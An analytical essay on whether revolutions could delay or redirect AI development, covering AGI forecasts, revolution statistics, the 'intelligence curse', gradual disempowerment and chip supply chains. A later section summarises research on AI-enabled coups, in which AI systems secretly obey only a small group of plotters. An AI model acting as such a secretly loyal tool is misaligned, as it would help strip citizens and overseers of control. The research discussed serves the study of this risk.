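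Forecasts of powerful AI differ by more than twenty years, partly because forecasters have different systems in mind. The earliest dates come from AI companies and mostly concern programming and AI research. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that, if current trends hold, AI systems could do tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks. OpenAI, in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (May 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of AI building its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028. Both companies sell the technology, and OpenAI's date is more a target than a forecast.

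In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, expected a "weakly general" AI system in August 2028. Such a system would have to pass for human in a typed conversation, do well in a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game, among other things. They expected a stronger general system in October 2032, which would also have to assemble a detailed model car from written instructions.

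The Forecasting Research Institute set a much higher standard in a survey of April and May 2026, which asked about AI that is better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they would, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress, so 2050 may be too late.

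### How many revolutions succeed

Political scientists who have counted the revolutions since 1900 disagree about what qualifies. Mark Beissinger of Princeton, who describes his data in a RevDem interview (*Mark R. Beissinger*, 2022), includes any mass siege of a government by its own people that aims to change the regime, even if it fails. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, counts mass campaigns to remove a country's leaders, secede or expel an occupier. That count extends Chenoweth's earlier work with Maria Stephan, which covered 323 campaigns up to 2006 (Epicenter, *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*). Clarke (2022), in *Revolutionary Violence and Counterrevolution*, counts only uprisings that brought down a regime. Levitsky and Way (2022), in *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, look for the rarer authoritarian regimes born of violent social revolutions,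 which break up the old state and try to transform society.

| Dataset | What it counts | Years | Total | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beissinger, in RevDem | Attempted revolutions | 1900–2014 | 345 | Under a quarter aimed to change the class structure |
| Chenoweth | Campaigns against rulers or occupiers | 1900–2019 | 628 | Of the 565 that had ended, 51% of nonviolent and 26% of violent ones succeeded |
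| Clarke | Successful revolutions | 1900–2015 | 123 | Counterrevolutions overthrew 22 of the new regimes |
| Levitsky and Way | Regimes born of social revolution | 1900–2015 | 20 | 17 were left-leaning |

Attempts at revolution have become more common. Grinin and Grinin cite Beissinger's count of 2.44 new attempts a year in the first half of the twentieth century and 4.10 a year between 1985 and 2014. But attempts now fail more often. Chenoweth finds that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns and only 8% of violent ones have succeeded since 2010. One reason is that movements have shrunk. The average nonviolent campaign of the 1990s involved 2.7% of the population at its peak, compared with 1.3% since 2010.

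These counts allow a crude estimate of whether a revolution would come before AGI. Clarke's total works out at slightly more than one successful revolution a year, and Levitsky and Way's at one social revolution every six years. If those rates continue and the world's roughly 195 countries share the risk equally, the chances for any one country are:

| | By late 2032 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| A successful revolution of any kind | about 3% | about 12% |
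| A social revolution | about 0.5% | about 2% |

Not even all the social revolutions abolished capitalism. Mexico and Bolivia, for example, left much of their economies in private hands. None of the 20 took place in a rich country with established elections.

The United States and China, which matter most for frontier AI, are also not typical places for a revolution. In recent decades revolutions have mostly broken out in lower-middle and middle-income countries whose corrupt, repressive leaders had long been in power. Americans are rich and can vote their leaders out. Beissinger nevertheless told RevDem in 2022 that the United States had become much more vulnerable to revolution under Donald Trump. He thought part of the public might well have revolted if the riot of 6 January 2021 had overturned the election.

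China's government came out of a social revolution, which makes another one there less likely. Levitsky and Way find that such regimes break down at barely a fifth of the annual rate of other autocracies, and that 71% of them last at least thirty years, compared with 19% of the others. They attribute this to the wars that usually follow a social revolution, which leave behind a united leadership, a loyal army and few rival organisations. Slowing AI worldwide through revolution would probably require one in both countries.

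### Quick revolutions and thorough ones

An urban revolution can be over within weeks. The 1986 uprising in the Philippines took four days. Democracy Paradox's *Mark Beissinger on Urban Civic Revolutions* (2022) gives 17 days for Ukraine's Orange Revolution of 2004 and 18 for Egypt's in 2011. Neither side can hold out for long in a paralysed city, because food runs low, cash machines empty and businesses close. But rural revolutionaries can hide from the army and fight for years. Mao's Communists needed 21 years to take power in China, and the Taliban needed 22 to retake it in Afghanistan.

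Quick revolutions seldom change the economy. To gather a large crowd within days, organisers accept everyone who wants the ruler gone, whatever else they believe. The new government then inherits the old state and its officials. *Revolution by the numbers* (Beissinger, 2024) finds that political freedom tends to improve at first, but corruption stays high and inequality usually gets worse. A coalition that had agreed only on removing a president would have no shared policy on data centres.

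Social revolutions, which did change economies, have almost disappeared. In Jacobin's *What Does Revolution Mean in the 21st Century*, Beissinger says none has taken power since the late 1970s or early 1980s. Levitsky and Way include a few later cases, such as Rwanda in 1994, because they also count attempts to overturn an ethnic or religious order. The end of the Soviet Union removed an important sponsor of social revolutions, and urbanisation left fewer peasants who might join them.

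There have been exceptions. In Bolivia in April 1952, miners and other armed civilians defeated the army in three days, and by the end of October the new government had nationalised the largest tin companies. Cuba's revolutionary government took over most large businesses within two years of winning power. Frontier AI might be even easier to nationalise, because it depends on a small number of companies and very large data centres.

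Keeping control would be harder. Clarke finds that attempts to restore the old regime succeed about half the time after a nonviolent revolution, but only about 10% of the time after a very violent one. Revolutionaries who have fought a war already have an army, while those who won through protest have to rely on the old regime's. Cuba had both kinds of revolution. A mostly nonviolent uprising installed a government in 1933, and a coup ended it after about 100 days. Fidel Castro's rebel army, which won in 1959, defeated several attempts to remove him, including the American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs. A government that closed the AI laboratories would give some very rich people a reason to organise an attempt to overthrow it.

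### Strikers, taxpayers and soldiers

Unarmed people can overthrow a government because it needs their cooperation, which workers can withdraw by striking. In the autumn of 1978, a strike by Iranian oil workers cut production by more than two-thirds, depriving the Shah of most of his income a few months before he fled. Governments also need the taxes that workers pay. In the United States, income and payroll taxes on individuals supply more than four-fifths of federal revenue, so the government depends on people having jobs.

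Soldiers and police can also refuse to obey, as Chenoweth says security forces did in Serbia in 2000 when they ignored orders to shoot at demonstrators. Large crowds make such refusals more likely because they include more people who know someone in the government or the army. Using force against demonstrators can bring more people onto the streets. Beissinger told Democracy Paradox that rulers fear this backlash most near their own offices, where everyone can see what the troops do.

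AI could reduce a revolution's chances if it replaced the workers who might strike, the taxpayers who fund the government and the soldiers who defend it. Several writers predict that this will happen, but no government has yet become independent of its people in this way.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) develops the comparison with oil states that Drago used against Mechanize. Drago and Laine expect any government or company that lives on income from AI to neglect ordinary people as those states do. One chapter suggests that today's power structures could then become permanent, with no way left for anyone to rise.

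Beissinger's research on revolutions gives this some support, since he finds that countries without large oil resources are more likely to have urban revolts. But Iran had plenty of oil in 1978, and the Shah still fell, partly because he needed people to pump it. AI would have a stronger effect than oil if it could run and maintain its own power stations and data centres, which it cannot do today.

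*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control without a coup or a machine rebellion. States have served their citizens partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, according to the paper. Each decision to replace people with AI might look sensible. A ministry that replaces its clerks saves money, and a party that lets AI write its policies may win more votes. As these decisions accumulate, institutions have less reason to pay attention to people. If this is right, a revolution would also be harder to start. Urban uprisings often begin with an outrage that everyone notices, such as a stolen election, and a gradual loss of influence might never provide one.

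Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, consider a faster route in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). Today even dictators need soldiers and civil servants to carry out their orders. A very small group could do without them if it had AI that surpassed the best human experts at planning, weapons design and hacking. Davidson and his co-authors think the likeliest plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI laboratories. They might have AI systems that obeyed only them, perhaps secretly, or they might keep the most capable systems to themselves. Nationalising the laboratories would remove private executives from the likely plotters but give the head of state more opportunity to stage a coup.

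Developers can try to train AI models to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells them to do this and compares it to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. But a determined ruler could use a different model or retrain one. A model that followed the rule might also refuse to help revolutionaries, who by definition act outside the government's rules.

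These effects would probably not arrive together. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI covers office work but not mainly physical jobs, so AI could meet it while armies still needed soldiers and power stations still needed engineers. Surveillance could weaken opposition sooner. A government doesn't have to replace its soldiers if AI can read their messages and identify those likely to disobey. According to Beissinger, Russia and China have already developed digital tools for controlling dissent and begun to export them to their allies.

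### Whether lost jobs would bring people onto the streets

AI could also make revolution more likely by giving more people a reason to revolt. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and 10% were more excited than concerned. Schneier and Sanders report similar unease in 2026, and that year's votes against data centres show that many Americans will act on it when they can.

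The people whose jobs AI threatens first are unusually well placed to protest. Beissinger used surveys from four recent uprisings, two in Ukraine and one each in Egypt and Tunisia, and found that educated, better-off city dwellers were overrepresented among the participants. Chatbots and coding agents compete with these people for work. Hiring of young graduates seems to have suffered already, and they have fewer dependants and less to lose than their parents. Chenoweth lists record unemployment among educated young people in some countries as one possible reason civil resistance has spread.

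Unemployed people can't strike, but they can gather in a central square, and urban revolts depend more on the size of the crowd there than on who has stopped work. Still, mass unemployment would take away the strike, one of a movement's best tactics. Chenoweth thinks recent movements have relied too much on demonstrations and neglected general strikes, which put more pressure on a government.

Anger is a poor predictor of revolution. Beissinger points out in Jacobin that most people with grievances suffer in silence. He identifies conditions, including corruption and long-serving leaders, that were present in about 80% of urban civic revolutions, but they also exist in many countries where nobody revolts. Governments can respond to anger with reforms or money. A public payment from AI profits, like the one Senator Sanders proposes, might calm people who would otherwise take to the streets.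 Americans who dislike AI can also still vote against it. Their success in local ballots gives them less reason to want a revolution, although that could change if state and federal governments kept ignoring the results.

If AI causes mass unemployment, the conditions for revolt may be best after office workers have lost their jobs and before governments can manage without soldiers and engineers. That period might last decades or only a few years. Companies would already have built very capable AI by then, so a revolt would come too late to prevent this, though it could still come in time to change who owns the machines.

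### Disorder as a brake

A revolution might slow AI unintentionally, as disorder after 1789 may have slowed French mechanisation. Russian industry after 1917 shows how large such an effect can be. In the official figures that Alec Nove collected in *An Economic History of the U.S.S.R.*, factory output in 1920 was about a seventh of its 1913 level, and steel production in 1921 was less than a twentieth of its pre-war level. The First World War, civil war and a foreign blockade also contributed to the fall. By 1926 factory output had slightly passed its 1913 level, though official figures may overstate the recovery.

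Russia lost more than a decade of industrial growth, but its rulers still wanted the same kind of industry. In December 1920, with most factories barely working, Lenin's government approved a plan for 30 large power stations. By 1926 the country was generating about 80% more electricity than in 1913. Farming and transport had also collapsed, which together with drought and the government's seizures of grain led to a famine in 1921–22 that killed around five million people.

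Russia imported much of its technology, so its collapse did little to delay engineers elsewhere. Frontier AI, however, depends on suppliers whose failure would delay every developer. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, largely in Taiwan, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips would otherwise double every year. If upheaval in Taiwan stopped production for three years, the stock would then be at most an eighth of what it would have been. Laboratories would still have their existing chips and could look for ways to use them better, so AI progress would slow but not stop.

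Disorder elsewhere would probably have less effect. In March 2022 Russia's invasion stopped production at two Ukrainian companies that supplied about half of the neon used in chipmaking. Chipmakers used their reserves, found other suppliers and kept producing chips. A revolution in the United States would do more damage, because it would hit Nvidia, the largest data centres and the investors who pay for them. But the factories in Taiwan could sell chips to other customers, some of whom might be building AI for their own governments.

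People who worry about losing control of AI might welcome any delay, even one caused by a revolution. But the disorder would also interrupt safety research and make it easier to steal models from laboratories. Inspectors could hardly verify a treaty in a collapsing country. A government under threat would probably reserve scarce chips for its army and police, which would redirect AI development, though hardly in the way most opponents of capitalism want.

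### What new rulers would want

After the disorder, the new rulers would decide whether to resume AI development, and their security would weigh heavily in the decision. Stephen Walt found in *Revolution and War* (1996) that revolutions raise the risk of war. Levitsky and Way support this with a larger set of cases, reporting that revolutionary governments are nearly twice as likely as others to be involved in a war. War does not always follow. Mexico's revolution, which Walt also studied, led to two American military interventions but no full-scale war between the countries.

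Social revolutions also tend to make states stronger. Levitsky and Way cite Theda Skocpol's argument that destroying old elites and mobilising the population can allow rapid industrial and military advances. A government with this capacity could use it to close data centres or to build them faster than private investors would. Its choice would depend largely on who had made the revolution. If its supporters were people who had lost their jobs to AI, restarting the same systems could turn them against the new rulers. A coalition united only by hatred of a corrupt president would put less pressure on the new rulers to either restrict AI or expand it.

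Iran's nuclear power programme shows that one government can act on both motives. The Shah had planned more than twenty reactors, and German engineers had partly built two at Bushehr. After the 1979 revolution, the new leaders abandoned most of the plan, which many of them considered a wasteful purchase from the West. Iraq invaded in 1980, and by the mid-1980s, with the war still going on, the same government had revived the programme. In 1987 it secretly obtained designs and parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.
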